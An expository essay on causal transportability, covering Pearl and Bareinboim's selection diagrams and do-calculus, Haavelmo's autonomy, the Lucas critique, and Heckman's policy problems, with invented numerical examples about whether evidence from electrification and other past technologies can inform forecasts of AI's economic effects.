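# Transportability and causal mechanisms: carrying historical evidence to novel cases

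## The problem of carrying a finding to a case unlike those studied

A causal finding is transportable when someone with evidence from one population, period or case (the source) can work out from it what a cause will do in another (the target), given some observations of the target and stated assumptions about what the two have in common. Statisticians, economists, computer scientists and philosophers have all worked on this problem under different names. Much of the theory concerns fairly simple transfers, such as a drug trial in one city whose result doctors want to use in another, but it also bears on a much harder kind, from historical episodes to something that has not happened yet.

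Factories began to install electric motors late in the nineteenth century, but decades passed before most of them got much more output per worker. Someone estimating how long firms will take to gain from artificial intelligence might reason that AI will take decades because electricity did. The source here is manufacturing during electrification, and the target is the economy that is adopting AI. Whether the inference is sound depends on what the person carries from the source to the target.

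A historical finding might be a frequency, such as the share of major technologies on some list that took more than twenty years to raise productivity. Applying it to AI means treating AI as another draw from that list, without making any claim about why the delays occurred. The finding might instead be a causal effect, such as the difference between a factory's output with motors and what the same factory would have produced without them. Or it might be a mechanism, the process by which motors made that difference. Perhaps owners had to rebuild their factories around the motor before it raised output. If so, someone asking about AI can check whether firms must reorganise before AI raises their output, and how fast they can do it.

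People often confuse the mechanism, the effect and the frequency, but the first can be identical in two places while the other two are quite different. Explaining why requires a little notation.

### Structural causal models and do(x)

*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) builds its theory of transportability on structural causal models. A structural causal model has one equation for each variable, describing how that variable arises from its causes, and a probability distribution over the background factors the model leaves unexplained. Each equation, with its unobserved inputs, represents one mechanism.

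A model of the factories needs only three variables. Let Z be whether the building is new, X whether the factory has electric motors, and Y its output per worker:

Z = f(e_Z)

X = g(Z, e_X)

Y = h(X, Z, e_Y)

Here f, g and h are the rules that turn causes into effects, and the e terms stand for everything else that affects each variable. Leaving a variable out of an equation is also an assumption. If Z were missing from the last line, the model would imply that the building's age makes no difference to output once the motors and the background factors are fixed.

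An intervention sets a variable from outside. The notation do(x) means that the analyst replaces the equation for X with a constant and leaves the other equations alone. Setting X differs from observing it, as an invented example shows. Suppose half the factories are new, and 80 per cent of the new ones but only 20 per cent of the old ones have motors. An old factory makes 100 units per worker with or without motors. A new one makes 120 without them and 140 with them. A surveyor who compares the factories finds an average of 132 units with motors and 104 without, a gap of 28. Most of that gap exists because motors are more common in new factories, which produce more even without them. If an experimenter put motors in every factory, average output would be 120 units per worker. With motors in none, it would be 110, so the causal effect is 10 units.

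In a second region, only one factory in ten is new, but the equation for output is the same. Motors still add 20 in a new building and nothing in an old one, so their average effect is 2. Using the average of 10 from the first region would overstate the effect fivefold, even though the mechanism is the same in both. The equation does carry over, and combined with the share of new buildings in the target region, it gives the right answer. If somebody later designs a motor that works well in old buildings, the equation changes, and a forecast from the old one will be wrong however accurately the buildings are counted.

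Pearl and Bareinboim assume that each mechanism in a model stays the same unless someone intervenes on it directly. Carrying a result to another population requires a further assumption about which mechanisms are the same there. In their framework, the analyst must state that assumption by marking in a diagram every mechanism that may differ.

### How the problem came to be posed

The problem is best known as external validity, a term the psychologist Donald Campbell introduced in 1957 and popularised with Julian Stanley in 1963. In the definition that Pearl and Bareinboim quote from them, external validity concerns the populations, settings, treatments and measurements to which an effect generalises. The literature that followed mostly catalogued threats, meaning things that can go wrong when a researcher applies a result elsewhere. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that it seldom gave conditions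 under which the transfer would be valid. They suggest this is because researchers look prudent when they list threats but expose themselves to attack when they state an assumption.

Economists had met the same difficulty earlier, because governments kept asking them about policies that did not exist yet. Trygve Haavelmo (1944) explained it with a car in *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws*, a chapter of his book on probability in econometrics. A driver on a flat, dry road can measure a very accurate relation between the position of the throttle and the car's top speed. That relation is enough to operate the car, but it doesn't explain how the car works, and it may fail as soon as any working part changes. Haavelmo said that such a relation has little autonomy, a term he took from Ragnar Frisch. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have a great deal of autonomy, because they describe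 some parts of the car whatever happens in the others.

A system of equations can represent the problem formally, with one equation for each mechanism. Solving the system expresses every variable it explains in terms of outside factors alone, and the solved version describes the data just as well as the original. If one of the original equations changes, the others still hold, but in general the whole solved system changes. A forecaster who knows only the solved version cannot tell which part to correct.

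Haavelmo also distinguished a relation's autonomy from its persistence. How long a relation lasts depends on which disturbances occur, so a fragile one can hold for decades if none of them disrupts it.

The claim that major technologies take decades to pay off may well hold only while the cost of rebuilding a firm and the supply of trained people stay within a familiar range.

Jacob Marschak applied this point to policy in 1953. According to *Causality and Econometrics* (Heckman and Pinto, 2022), econometricians wanted to advise post-war governments using models fitted to data from the Depression, and Marschak worked out what they would need to know to forecast the effects of a policy that was absent from their data. The argument became famous in the form that Robert Lucas gave it in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). People decide what to buy, produce and invest partly based on their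 expectations. A change of policy changes those expectations, so it also changes the relations that an economist has estimated from people's past behaviour.

The standard example is the Phillips curve, the relation between inflation and unemployment. In the United States, low unemployment tended to go with high inflation during the 1960s, but the data since 1970 look like a random cloud of points, according to the St. Louis Fed's *What Is the Phillips Curve (and Why Has It Flattened)?* In 1970 policymakers tried to move back along the curve by accepting higher unemployment in exchange for lower inflation. Unemployment rose, but so did inflation, from 4.8 to 5.3 per cent, according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *The Phillips Curve Goes Awry* (2016).

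Lucas had a model of why a curve like this would mislead. Producers see the price of their own good but cannot tell at once whether all prices have risen or only theirs, so they produce more when prices run ahead of what they expected. If everyone expects inflation of π, output follows

output = normal output + k × (actual inflation − π)

where k is a positive number. Over years in which π stays put, an economist who plots output against inflation finds a dependable upward slope, and may take it for a menu from which a government can choose. Let the government choose permanently higher inflation, and π rises with it. The bracket is zero on average, as before, and output gains nothing. The break of 1970 does not prove that this is what happened, since other things changed too, but it is the sort of break that the model implies.

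The errors can be large. Lucas considered an investment tax credit that is usually off and comes on for about a year at a time. Firms hurry to invest while it lasts, and on his assumptions the effect is about 4.5 times what an economist would forecast by treating the credit as permanent. But his critique concerns people who adapt to new rules, while the question with AI is how technological change shifts production. Lucas left such shifts to a footnote, where he said that random drift probably describes them well.

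### Forecasting what nobody has tried

In *Econometric Causality*, James Heckman (2008) sorts the questions that policy analysts face into three problems. One is to evaluate a past intervention in the place where it happened. Another is to forecast what that intervention would do in a different environment. Heckman calls this the problem of external validity, "also known as transportability" in his lecture slides with the same title (Heckman 2023). The most ambitious is to forecast the effects of an intervention that nobody has tried. Heckman and Pinto later added a fourth problem, understanding the mechanisms that produce the effects, and placed it before the two forecasting problems.

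Measuring how motors affected American factories is evaluation. Predicting how a coding assistant that helped programmers at one firm would affect those at another is forecasting in a new environment. Advanced AI, meaning systems that could do most of the intellectual work people now do, belongs mostly with the untried interventions, because no economy has yet experienced it and there is no earlier effect to carry over.

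Heckman counts an intervention as already tried if it matches past ones in its generic characteristics, such as a tax rate, and differs only in who receives it or when. AI has several predecessors if it is described as a general-purpose technology, one that is used across most of the economy and needs complementary changes to deliver its benefits, but none if it is described as a machine that can do research, including research on better machines. Both descriptions are true. The choice between them should depend on which characteristics are part of the mechanism that produces the outcome. The general-purpose description may be good enough for predicting how long firms need to reorganise, but probably not for predicting the pace of invention.

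Past data can sometimes predict the effect of an untried intervention. *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy* (Heckman, 2010) gives an example. Suppose the financial return to a college degree has never varied, and someone wants to know how many more students would enrol if it rose. Tuition has varied, and in the model a student enrols when the expected return exceeds the cost. Only the difference between return and cost matters, so a rise in the return should have the same effect as an equal cut in tuition, which the data cover. This inference holds only if students give the two equal weight. A student who cannot borrow, for example, might respond strongly to lower tuition now but hardly at all to higher pay in ten years.

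Heckman draws a more general lesson from Marschak, which is that a forecaster often does not need a complete model, only the combination of quantities that stays fixed under the change in question. For AI, that would mean finding something that has varied in the past and that enters the same equation in the same way as the thing that is new. The cost of having a machine do a task is a candidate because it has fallen many times before, though never for so wide a range of tasks.

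### Why resemblance is not enough

Many arguments about AI and history rely on resemblance. For example, people compare AI to electricity because both spread through the whole economy, needed expensive infrastructure and attracted extravagant predictions. Critics respond by listing differences, and the two sides then argue over whether the similarities outnumber the differences. But shared features do not justify applying a finding about one case to the other until someone explains how those features relate to the outcome.

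In an example from Pearl and Bareinboim, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to apply the result in New York, where people's language skills differ. Language skill does not affect the treatment or the outcome, but it is correlated with age, which nobody recorded and which does affect the response to treatment. If New Yorkers are the same age but learn the language earlier, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, but if they are older, it may need correcting. The recorded data can be the same in both cases, so even perfect knowledge of them would not show which case holds. Researchers would need to know how the difference in language skill arose.

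Even the closest animal model can differ from humans in ways that matter when applying a finding to people. In *Comparative process tracing*, Russo (2009) reviews the philosopher Daniel Steel's work on extrapolation and describes research on aflatoxin, a suspected carcinogen. Rats proved to be the closest animal model for humans, but more detailed study also found significant differences in metabolism between the two species. Researchers had to allow for these differences before they applied the results to people.

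A forecaster who knows the causal structure that two cases share can tell which of their differences matter. In the factory example, the equation for output shows that the proportion of new buildings matters and the colour of the walls does not. The forecaster can also use a source whose effect clearly differs from the target's, such as the region where motors added 2 units rather than 10, and can tell which few facts about the target are worth collecting.

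This approach requires knowledge of the structure. Haavelmo thought that finding autonomous relations was an art, a matter of "intuition and factual knowledge", and Russo points out that different mechanisms can generate the same probability distribution, so data that fit one mechanism may also fit its rivals. Another worry, known as the extrapolator's circle, is that anyone who knows the target well enough to vouch for its mechanisms hardly needs the source. In *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics* (1999), Heckman, a leading advocate of structural models, judged their empirical record "at best, mixed" and conceded that economic data had yielded few stable parameters.

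That is a good reason to distrust a confident story about mechanisms, but a weaker reason to fall back on the historical frequency alone. Anyone who projects a delay of decades from electricity to AI also assumes that the processes behind the earlier delay still operate, or that the changes in them happen to cancel out.

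## Selection diagrams and transport formulas

Pearl and Bareinboim's theory applies when researchers can run experiments in the source but can only observe the target. The analyst draws a diagram of the mechanisms in both, marks the ones that may differ, and tries to rewrite the effect in the target using only quantities that researchers could have measured. The result is called a transport formula, and if the analyst can't find one, there is a way to prove that none exists.

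P stands for probabilities in the source and P* for probabilities in the target, and a vertical bar means "given". P(y | do(x), z) is the probability of outcome y in the source among units with Z = z when someone sets X to x. A source experiment can measure it. P*(y | do(x)) is the probability of y in the target when someone sets X to x. It is unknown because nobody has run that experiment in the target.

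### Marking what may differ

A causal graph has a node for each variable, with an arrow running into it from every other variable in its equation. In the factory model, arrows run from the building's age to motors and output, and from motors to output. If an unobserved factor may affect two variables, the analyst joins them with a dashed double-headed arrow. For example, a talented owner might buy motors early and also get more out of the workers. The graph contains no numbers and does not specify the form of any equation.

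A selection diagram is this graph with extra nodes, called selection nodes, which Pearl and Bareinboim draw as squares and label S. They draw an arrow from a selection node to a variable whenever the variable's equation, or the distribution of its unobserved inputs, might differ between source and target. Suspecting a difference is therefore enough to add a node, but omitting one requires the stronger assumption that the mechanism is the same in both places. An analyst who has no idea how the two places compare must add a node for every variable, which makes the source evidence useless.

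For the region where only one factory in ten is new, the analyst needs one selection node, pointing at the building's age. If the target also has a motor that works well in old buildings, the analyst needs a second node, pointing at output. Selection nodes can also represent a missing arrow. *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2011) gives the example of a treatment that affects the outcome in the source but not in the target. A selection node pointing at the outcome represents this difference.

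In their slides *Generalizability in Causal Inference* (2019), Cinelli and Bareinboim describe the selection node as a switch. In one position the model generates the source population, and in the other, written s*, it generates the target. By definition, then,

P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), s*)

This lets the analyst compare two populations by checking in one graph whether the outcome still depends on the switch after accounting for certain other variables.

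The target effect is transportable if it has the same value in every model that fits the diagram, the source data, the source experiments and the target observations. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) uses the same definition. If two models fit the diagram and all the evidence but give different values for the target effect, it is not transportable.

### Blocked paths and the three rules

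An analyst finds out whether one variable carries information about another by looking at the paths between them. A path is any sequence of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point. D-separation is the test for whether a set of known variables blocks every path.

On a chain such as motors → factory layout → output, knowing the layout blocks the path, because learning about the motors then adds no information about output along that route. Knowing a common cause also blocks the path between its two effects. But a path that runs through a common effect is blocked until we take that effect, or something it causes, into account. For example, two coin tosses are independent, but once we know that at least one coin landed tails, learning that the first landed heads tells us that the second landed tails. This is easy to forget, and it causes trouble in two of the examples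 below.

Pearl's do-calculus (1995) has three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(x). Each rule has a condition that the analyst checks on the graph after erasing the arrows into X, because an intervention overrides whatever normally determines X.

- Rule 1 removes an observation. If Z gives no further information about Y once X is set and W is known, then P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w).
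- Rule 2 replaces an intervention with an observation. If the only unblocked paths between Z and Y start with an arrow out of Z, then P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w). Seeing Z is then as good as setting it.
- Rule 3 removes an intervention. In the simplest case, if Z has no causal route to Y, then P(y | do(x), do(z)) = P(y | do(x)).

Analysts usually apply these rules to eliminate do(x), so that they can estimate an effect without an experiment. For transport, the aim is instead to separate the interventions from the selection nodes, as Pearl (2012) explains in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*. A term with do(x) but no s* describes an experiment in the source, and a term with s* but no do(x) describes an observation in the target. Only a term with both is a problem, because it describes an experiment in the target.

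### Age: reweighting the effect

In the simplest of Pearl and Bareinboim's three examples, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and measure the effect of a treatment in every age group. They want to know the effect in New York, where people are older on average. Age affects who seeks treatment and how they fare, and the only selection node points at age. With Z for age, the derivation takes four lines:

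P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), s*)

= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z, s*) P(z | do(x), s*)

= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | s*)

= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

The second line splits the population by age and adds up the groups, which is ordinary probability. In the third, Rule 1 removes s* from the first term, because the two cities differ only in age and each group's age is known. Rule 3 removes do(x) from the second term, because treatment doesn't change anybody's age. The last line, the transport formula, takes the effect at each age from Los Angeles and the proportion of people at each age from New York.

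Demographers have reweighted figures like this for more than a century and call it standardisation. The theory adds that, for the result to be right, the variables used for the reweighting must block every path from the selection nodes to the outcome once X is set. Pearl and Bareinboim call such a set S-admissible. If the researchers measured these variables before treatment, they can use the formula.

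Here is an invented case from technology. A machine raises output by 10 per cent in plants with skilled workers and by 2 per cent in plants without them. Half the plants in the source are skilled, so the average rise is 6 per cent. In the target only a fifth are skilled, and the formula gives

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 per cent

Carrying over the 6 per cent would overstate the effect by two thirds. But the 3.6 per cent depends on several assumptions. The 10 and 2 per cent must be effects of the machine, not of other differences between plants that bought one and plants that did not. A skilled plant must also gain as much from the machine in the target as in the source. If half of the skilled plants' extra gain came from nearby repair shops, which the target lacks, the machine would raise output in the target's skilled plants by only 6 per cent, and the average effect would be 2.8 per cent.

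The machine must also not change the plants' skill level. If it attracts skilled workers or trains the existing ones, skill lies on the causal path and the target requires a different formula. Both kinds of plant must occur in the source, a condition called positivity. One plant's machine must not affect another plant's output, for instance by taking its customers. Where units do affect each other, the network that connects them can also differ between source and target. *Transportable Causal Effect Estimation across Networks under Interference* (2026) uses one selection node for a shift in the units' characteristics and another for a shift in the network's structure.

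The 3.6 per cent figure is an average over plants that gives a small workshop the same weight as a giant mill, so it can differ from the change in total output. If the skilled fifth of plants made two fifths of the target's output to begin with, total output would rise by 5.2 per cent.

### Language skill: when reweighting goes wrong

In the language example from the previous section, the researchers recorded skill, which is only a proxy for age, and not age itself. If the two cities have the same ages and New Yorkers simply learn the language younger, the selection node points at skill. The path from the node to the outcome then runs

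S → skill ← age → outcome

Skill is a common effect on this path, so the path is blocked as long as the analyst leaves skill alone. Pearl and Bareinboim's formula is just

P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x))

and the Los Angeles result carries over as it stands. Adjusting for skill would unblock the path and introduce an error that wasn't there before. A fluent New Yorker and a fluent Angeleno are likely to differ in age, so they are likely to respond differently.

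In a hypothetical example, a treatment tested in a Los Angeles trial raises the recovery rate by 26 percentage points in group A and 14 points in group B. Each group makes up half of the people there, so the average effect is 20 points. In New York, 70 per cent of people belong to group A.

If group A means people over fifty, and the cities differ only in age, the reweighting formula applies. The effect in New York is 0.7 × 26 + 0.3 × 14 = 22.4 points.

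But group A might mean fluent speakers. Suppose the treatment adds 30 points for the old and 10 for the young, that half of Los Angeles is old, and that 80 per cent of the old and 20 per cent of the young there are fluent. These figures give the trial results above. If New York has the same ages but 60 per cent of its young people are fluent, then 70 per cent of New Yorkers are fluent and the true effect is still 20 points. If instead New Yorkers of a given age are as likely to be fluent as Angelenos of that age, then 70 per cent can be fluent only if five sixths of the city is old, and the true effect is about 26.7 points.

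So the same trial results and the same 70 per cent are consistent with 20, 22.4 and 26.7. When group A consists of fluent speakers, reweighting gives the wrong answer however the difference arose. Pearl and Bareinboim point out more generally that any distribution of treatment, outcome and Z that the language diagram can generate could also have come from the age diagram, although the two diagrams require different formulas.

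Studies of technology often use proxies like this, such as years of schooling for the skill that makes a machine productive. If workers in the target have more schooling because governments raised the school-leaving age, but their skill is unchanged, an analyst who reweights by schooling will predict too large an effect. If the workers are also more skilled, an analyst who leaves the source effect unadjusted will predict too small an effect.

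### A variable on the causal path

In Pearl and Bareinboim's remaining example, the treatment affects Z. They imagine a drug trial that finds that cholesterol is a good predictor of heart disease. Manufacturers respond by selling products that lower cholesterol, so by the time anyone reassesses the drug, cholesterol no longer responds to it as it did in the trial. The selection node points to cholesterol, which lies between the drug and the disease.

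The formula is now

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z | x)

The weight for each level of Z is now its proportion among people in the target population who take the drug, rather than in the whole target population. Strictly, the analyst needs P*(z | do(x)), the distribution of Z that would result if everyone there took the drug. If no unobserved factor affects both drug-taking and cholesterol, the analyst can use the observed P*(z | x) instead, by Rule 2. If there is such a factor, the analyst could run a second, shorter experiment in the target population that measures only how Z responds to the drug.

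Past technologies often fit this pattern, because whether adoption pays off depends on what the adopter does next. As an invented example, let X be whether a firm adopts a technology, Z whether it then reorganises its work, and Y whether the project succeeds. In the source, projects succeed with probability 0.6 at adopters that reorganise and 0.2 at adopters that do not, and 30 per cent of adopters reorganise. The overall success rate is

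0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32

In the target, 70 per cent of adopters reorganise, perhaps because consultants now know how to do it. The success rate becomes

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48

An analyst who used the age formula by mistake would weight by the share of all firms that reorganise. If half the firms adopt and a tenth of the non-adopters reorganise anyway, this share is 40 per cent and the formula gives 0.36.

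The 0.48 is correct only if reorganising and not reorganising each lead to success as often in the target as in the source. The firms that chose to adopt must also reorganise at the same rate as all firms would if made to adopt. Finally, nothing unobserved may affect both reorganisation and success, a condition that is easier to miss than the other two.

Suppose instead that reorganisation achieves nothing, and that the well-managed 30 per cent of firms in the source reorganise and also succeed more often because of their management. The source success rates would still be 0.6 for firms that reorganised and 0.2 for the rest. If consultants then persuade another 40 per cent of firms to reorganise without improving their management, the overall success rate stays at 0.32, and the forecast of 0.48 is far too high. In the diagram, reorganisation is a common effect of management and the selection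 node, so splitting the firms by reorganisation unblocks the path between the two. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013) prove in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* that no transport formula exists if hidden factors also link reorganisation to success.

It is also possible to treat a longer process link by link. Suppose adoption affects reorganisation only through the budget that a firm sets aside for redesigning its work, and call the budget W. If only the step from budget to reorganisation has changed, Pearl and Bareinboim's method gives

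P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) Σ_w P(w | do(x)) P*(z | w)

Suppose half of all adopters set aside a large budget, as they did in the source. If 90 per cent of firms in the target with a large budget reorganise and 50 per cent of those with a small one do, the average is 70 per cent and the success rate is again 0.48. P*(z | w) can be estimated from any firms in the target with large and small redesign budgets, whether or not they are adopters, so in principle an analyst could make the forecast before many firms there had adopted the technology. This requires two more assumptions, that adoption affects reorganisation only through the budget and that nothing unobserved affects both reorganisation and either adoption or the budget.

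### Direct and trivial transportability

An effect is directly transportable when it is the same in the target as in the source, as in the version of the language example where ages match. People usually hope for this when they apply a finding elsewhere. *Reframing Population-Adjusted Indirect Comparisons as a Transportability Problem* (2026), which concerns the evidence health systems use to decide which treatments to pay for, gives two situations in which it may hold. Either nothing that differs between the populations changes the effect, or the characteristics that do change it have the same distribution in both. Many real populations meet neither condition.

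If the only selection node points at X, the populations differ only in who gets the treatment and why. This difference never matters for the effect of X because, as Pearl and Bareinboim note, randomisation in the source experiment "washes away such differences". For example, firms may adopt AI for quite different reasons than factory owners had for buying motors. That alone does not prevent the effect of adoption from transferring, although it matters a great deal when forecasting how many firms will adopt.

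A causal effect is trivially transportable when observations in the target alone are enough to identify it. If X affects Y with no hidden common cause, but the mechanism for Y differs between source and target in some unknown way, the effect in the target can't be inferred from the source experiment. The experiment isn't needed, though, because P*(y | do(x)) equals P*(y | x), the rate of the outcome among those in the target who already have X.

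### A case where transport is impossible

Adding a hidden common cause of X and Y to that last diagram produces the smallest diagram in which the effect of X on Y cannot be transported. Bareinboim and Pearl prove that it cannot by constructing two models that match on all the evidence but give different effects. Their models are logical formulas on zeros and ones, but a story about firms has the same structure.

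A technology suits half of all firms. Each firm knows whether the technology suits it, but outsiders cannot tell. Firms that choose for themselves adopt the technology exactly when it suits them. In the source, a firm gets into trouble if it adopts an unsuitable technology or fails to adopt a suitable one. So no firm gets into trouble when firms choose for themselves, but half do when an experimenter makes every firm adopt.

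In the target, every firm is in trouble. One explanation is that the rule has reversed, so that firms whose choice matches their type are now in trouble and the others are fine. Another is that firms are in trouble whatever they choose, perhaps because of a recession.

| Share of firms in trouble | If the rule has reversed | If every firm suffers regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Source, firms choose | 0 | 0 |
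| Source, all must adopt | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Target, firms choose | 1 | 1 |
| Target, all must adopt | 1/2 | 1 |

The explanations match in the first three rows, which contain everything observable, but differ in the fourth, the quantity the analyst wants. A larger sample would only measure the first three rows more precisely.

Transport fails in this diagram because two problems occur together. The outcome mechanism may have changed, and firms choose for reasons that outsiders do not observe. If there were no hidden common cause, the analyst could estimate the effect from firms in the target that have already adopted. The source experiment would carry over directly if the diagram had no selection node at the outcome. Both problems are quite likely with a new technology.

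### What completeness promises

The procedure in Pearl and Bareinboim's 2014 paper handles many diagrams but misses some transportable effects. Bareinboim and Pearl's 2013 paper gives an algorithm that finds them all. It breaks the effect into pieces according to which variables share hidden common causes, then checks whether target observations or source experiments can supply the value of each piece. If they can supply every piece, the algorithm returns a correct formula. Otherwise, it stops at a structure called an s-hedge. Roughly, this is a cluster of variables that are linked by hidden common causes and feed into the outcome. The cluster includes both the treatment and a mechanism that may differ. The story about the firms is the smallest example. The changed mechanism can also lie well upstream of the outcome, so checking the outcome's own equation is not enough.

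Bareinboim and Pearl prove that an effect is transportable if and only if the diagram contains no s-hedge for it, and that the three rules of the do-calculus are enough to derive every transport formula that exists. This completeness means that when the algorithm fails, any other method using the same diagram and the same kinds of data would fail too. Cinelli and Bareinboim write of the parallel result for a single population that "no other method can do better" without extra assumptions.

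Extra assumptions can make an effect transportable even when the algorithm fails. Pearl and Bareinboim describe their 2014 results as a "worst case analysis", because the diagram allows every variable to change the effect of every other. Analysts can often rule out that worst case. Suppose the analyst is confident that whatever differs in the target adds the same amount to a firm's output with the technology as without it. The level of output in the target is still unknown, but the gain from adopting is the same as in the source, even with a selection node at output and a hidden common cause. The algorithm cannot use this assumption, because a diagram cannot represent it. When the algorithm fails, the evidence may also still confine the answer to a useful range.

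A correct formula also guarantees the right answer only with unlimited, accurate data, so small samples and measurement errors are a separate problem. It further assumes that researchers can experiment in the source. For most past technologies they can't, and nobody assigned electric motors to factories at random, for example. The analyst must then estimate the effect in the source from observations, with all the usual difficulties, before asking whether it can be transported.

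### The diagram is an input

The formulas are reliable only if the selection nodes are placed correctly, and the theory offers no guidance on where to put them. Pearl and Bareinboim admit that this takes more knowledge than drawing an ordinary causal graph, since the analyst has to understand two places and how they compare. They argue that any justified transfer depends on such knowledge, and that a diagram at least exposes it to criticism. That seems right, but a correct derivation can still give a wrong forecast if the nodes are misplaced, and the mathematics may make the forecast look better supported than it is.

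An analyst can reject a diagram if it implies that certain variables are independent and the data show otherwise. *Transportability without Graphs* (2025) uses a Bayesian method to look for S-admissible sets without a given graph, but it still assumes that the source and target share one. Diagrams that fit the same data can also lead to different answers, as in the age and language skill example.

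The standard theory assumes more than the position of the nodes. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) lists its requirements: the same variables in both settings, the same arrows between them, the same meaning for each intervention, and a known set of mechanisms that may differ. These are usually reasonable for a drug trial in two cities, but it is not obvious that "adopt the technology" is the same intervention for electric motors and AI.

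Even so, the diagram helps to work out what people disagree about. Someone who expects AI to take decades to pay off because electricity did is leaving out the selection nodes at reorganisation and success. A critic who replies that firms can now reorganise much faster adds a node at reorganisation. If the other assumptions behind the 0.48 hold, the two could settle the matter by finding out how many AI adopters reorganise. Another critic might say that AI systems will make reorganisation unnecessary, because they can fit into a firm's existing work as a new employee does. This critic adds a node at success. If firms also adopt AI for reasons that outsiders cannot observe, this is the diagram of the firms in trouble, and even a perfect record of electrification would not determine the answer.

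## Combining several past cases, and bounding the answer when they do not settle it

Railways, telephones and computers, like electrification, left records that could inform a forecast about AI, and each differs from AI in its own way. Firms might reorganise around AI about as readily as they did around one of these technologies, while the gains from reorganising might be closer to those from another. An analyst who knew this could use the first technology to estimate how readily firms will reorganise and the second to estimate how much they will gain.

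### One link from each source

Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *Meta-Transportability of Causal Effects*, work out when this is possible. In their simplest example, X affects Y only through an intermediate variable Z. Source A may differ from the target in the mechanism for Y, and source B in the mechanism for Z. Hidden factors may link X to Z, and others may link X to Y, so observations of the target cannot fill the gap that either source leaves. Neither source determines the effect alone, but together they do:

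P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P_A(z | do(x)) P_B(y | do(z))

To derive this, the analyst splits the effect by the value of Z, then uses Rule 2 of the do-calculus to replace observing Z with setting it, which is valid if no hidden factor affects both Z and Y. Rule 3 then allows the analyst to remove do(x) from the term for Y, because X affects Y only through Z. Source A can supply the remaining term for Z, and source B the term for Y.

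As an invented example, suppose X is adopting a technology, Z is reorganising the firm, and Y is success. In country A, firms find it as easy to reorganise as in the target, but the market is small and reorganising gains them little. In country B, few firms know how to reorganise, but those that do gain as much as they would in the target.

| | Share of adopters that reorganise | Success rate if they do | Success rate if they don't | Success rate if all firms adopt |
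|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 80% | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| Country B | 10% | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Target | 80% (from A) | 0.7 (from B) | 0.2 (from B) | 0.60 |

About three quarters of adopters fail in each country, and yet the correct forecast for the target is that most will succeed.

Meta-analysis, the standard way to combine studies, would average the two overall results, usually giving more weight to the more precise one. Any weighted average of 0.28 and 0.25 lies between them, far from 0.60. Bareinboim and Pearl (2016), in *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem*, object that averaging tends to "blur, rather than exploit" the differences between studies. Averaging is sensible when every study measures the same quantity with some error. Meta-analysts also have models in which the true effect varies from study to study, but these describe variation in the whole effect and don't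 identify which link varies, so they give no reason to expect a result outside the range of the studies.

Adding sources does not always help. Bareinboim and Pearl point out that if every source may differ from the target in the same mechanisms, and one source is not enough, then combining them is not enough either. None of the past technologies could do research by itself, so ten of them may be no better than one for a forecast that depends on that difference.

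### Experiments on only some of the variables

The example assumes that researchers could set adoption in one country and reorganisation in the other. Often they can experiment on only a few variables, and not the same ones everywhere. Bareinboim and Pearl, in *Transportability from Multiple Environments with Limited Experiments*, call the general problem mz-transportability, with m for multiple sources and z for the variables open to experiment. An effect is mz-transportable if it has the same value in every model that fits the selection diagrams, the observations from every place, and the results of whatever experiments researchers could run in each. Those experiments may include a few in the target itself.

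In one example, researchers want to know how cholesterol affects heart failure but cannot set cholesterol directly. One study randomises diet, which comes before cholesterol, and another manipulates a biomarker that lies between cholesterol and the heart. Under the assumed causal diagrams, the two studies together determine the effect of cholesterol in a third population, though neither does alone. It can also matter whether the experiments come from the same source. In another example, an effect is transportable if one source has experiments on two variables, but not if each of two sources has an experiment on only one of them.

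The algorithm for this problem takes a selection diagram for each source, the observations and experimental results from each place, and the effect the analyst wants. Like the single-source algorithm, it works piece by piece. If the target's observations do not supply a piece, however, it can search every place for a useful experiment where the relevant mechanisms match the target's. When several places qualify, it takes a weighted average of their results, but it only averages estimates of the same piece.

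The algorithm returns either a transport formula, which specifies what to take from each place, or a failure message with the part of the diagram that prevents transport. Bareinboim and Pearl proved that failure again means no formula exists. They suggest that the analyst might then assume, for example, that a relationship is linear or never changes direction.

### When the evidence leaves a range

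The analyst can also accept a range of values for the target quantity. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, consider every model that fits the diagram and the source data, and look for the largest value the quantity takes in any of them. If the evidence yields this upper limit, they call the quantity partially transportable. The same method gives a lower limit.

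The arithmetic is easy when the outcome is simply success or failure. Suppose that half the firms in some source adopted a technology, for reasons that outsiders could not observe. Of all firms, 40 per cent adopted and succeeded, and 10 per cent adopted and failed. How many would have succeeded if every firm had adopted? If all the non-adopters would have failed, the answer is 40 per cent, and if all of them would have succeeded, it is 90. So

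0.40 ≤ P(success | do(adopt)) ≤ 0.40 + 0.50 = 0.90

The lower limit is the share of firms that adopted and succeeded, and the upper limit adds all the firms that did not adopt. The success rate among adopters, 80 per cent, lies between these limits, but nothing in the data favours it over other values in the range.

If the mechanism for success is the same in the target, including the mix of firms, the range applies there too. Other sources can then narrow it. Suppose 80 per cent of firms in a second country adopted, and 56 per cent of all firms adopted and succeeded. The range there is 0.56 to 0.76. If success depends on adoption in the same way in both countries and in the target, the answer must lie in both ranges, so the narrower one applies. If the ranges did not overlap, that assumption would be false.

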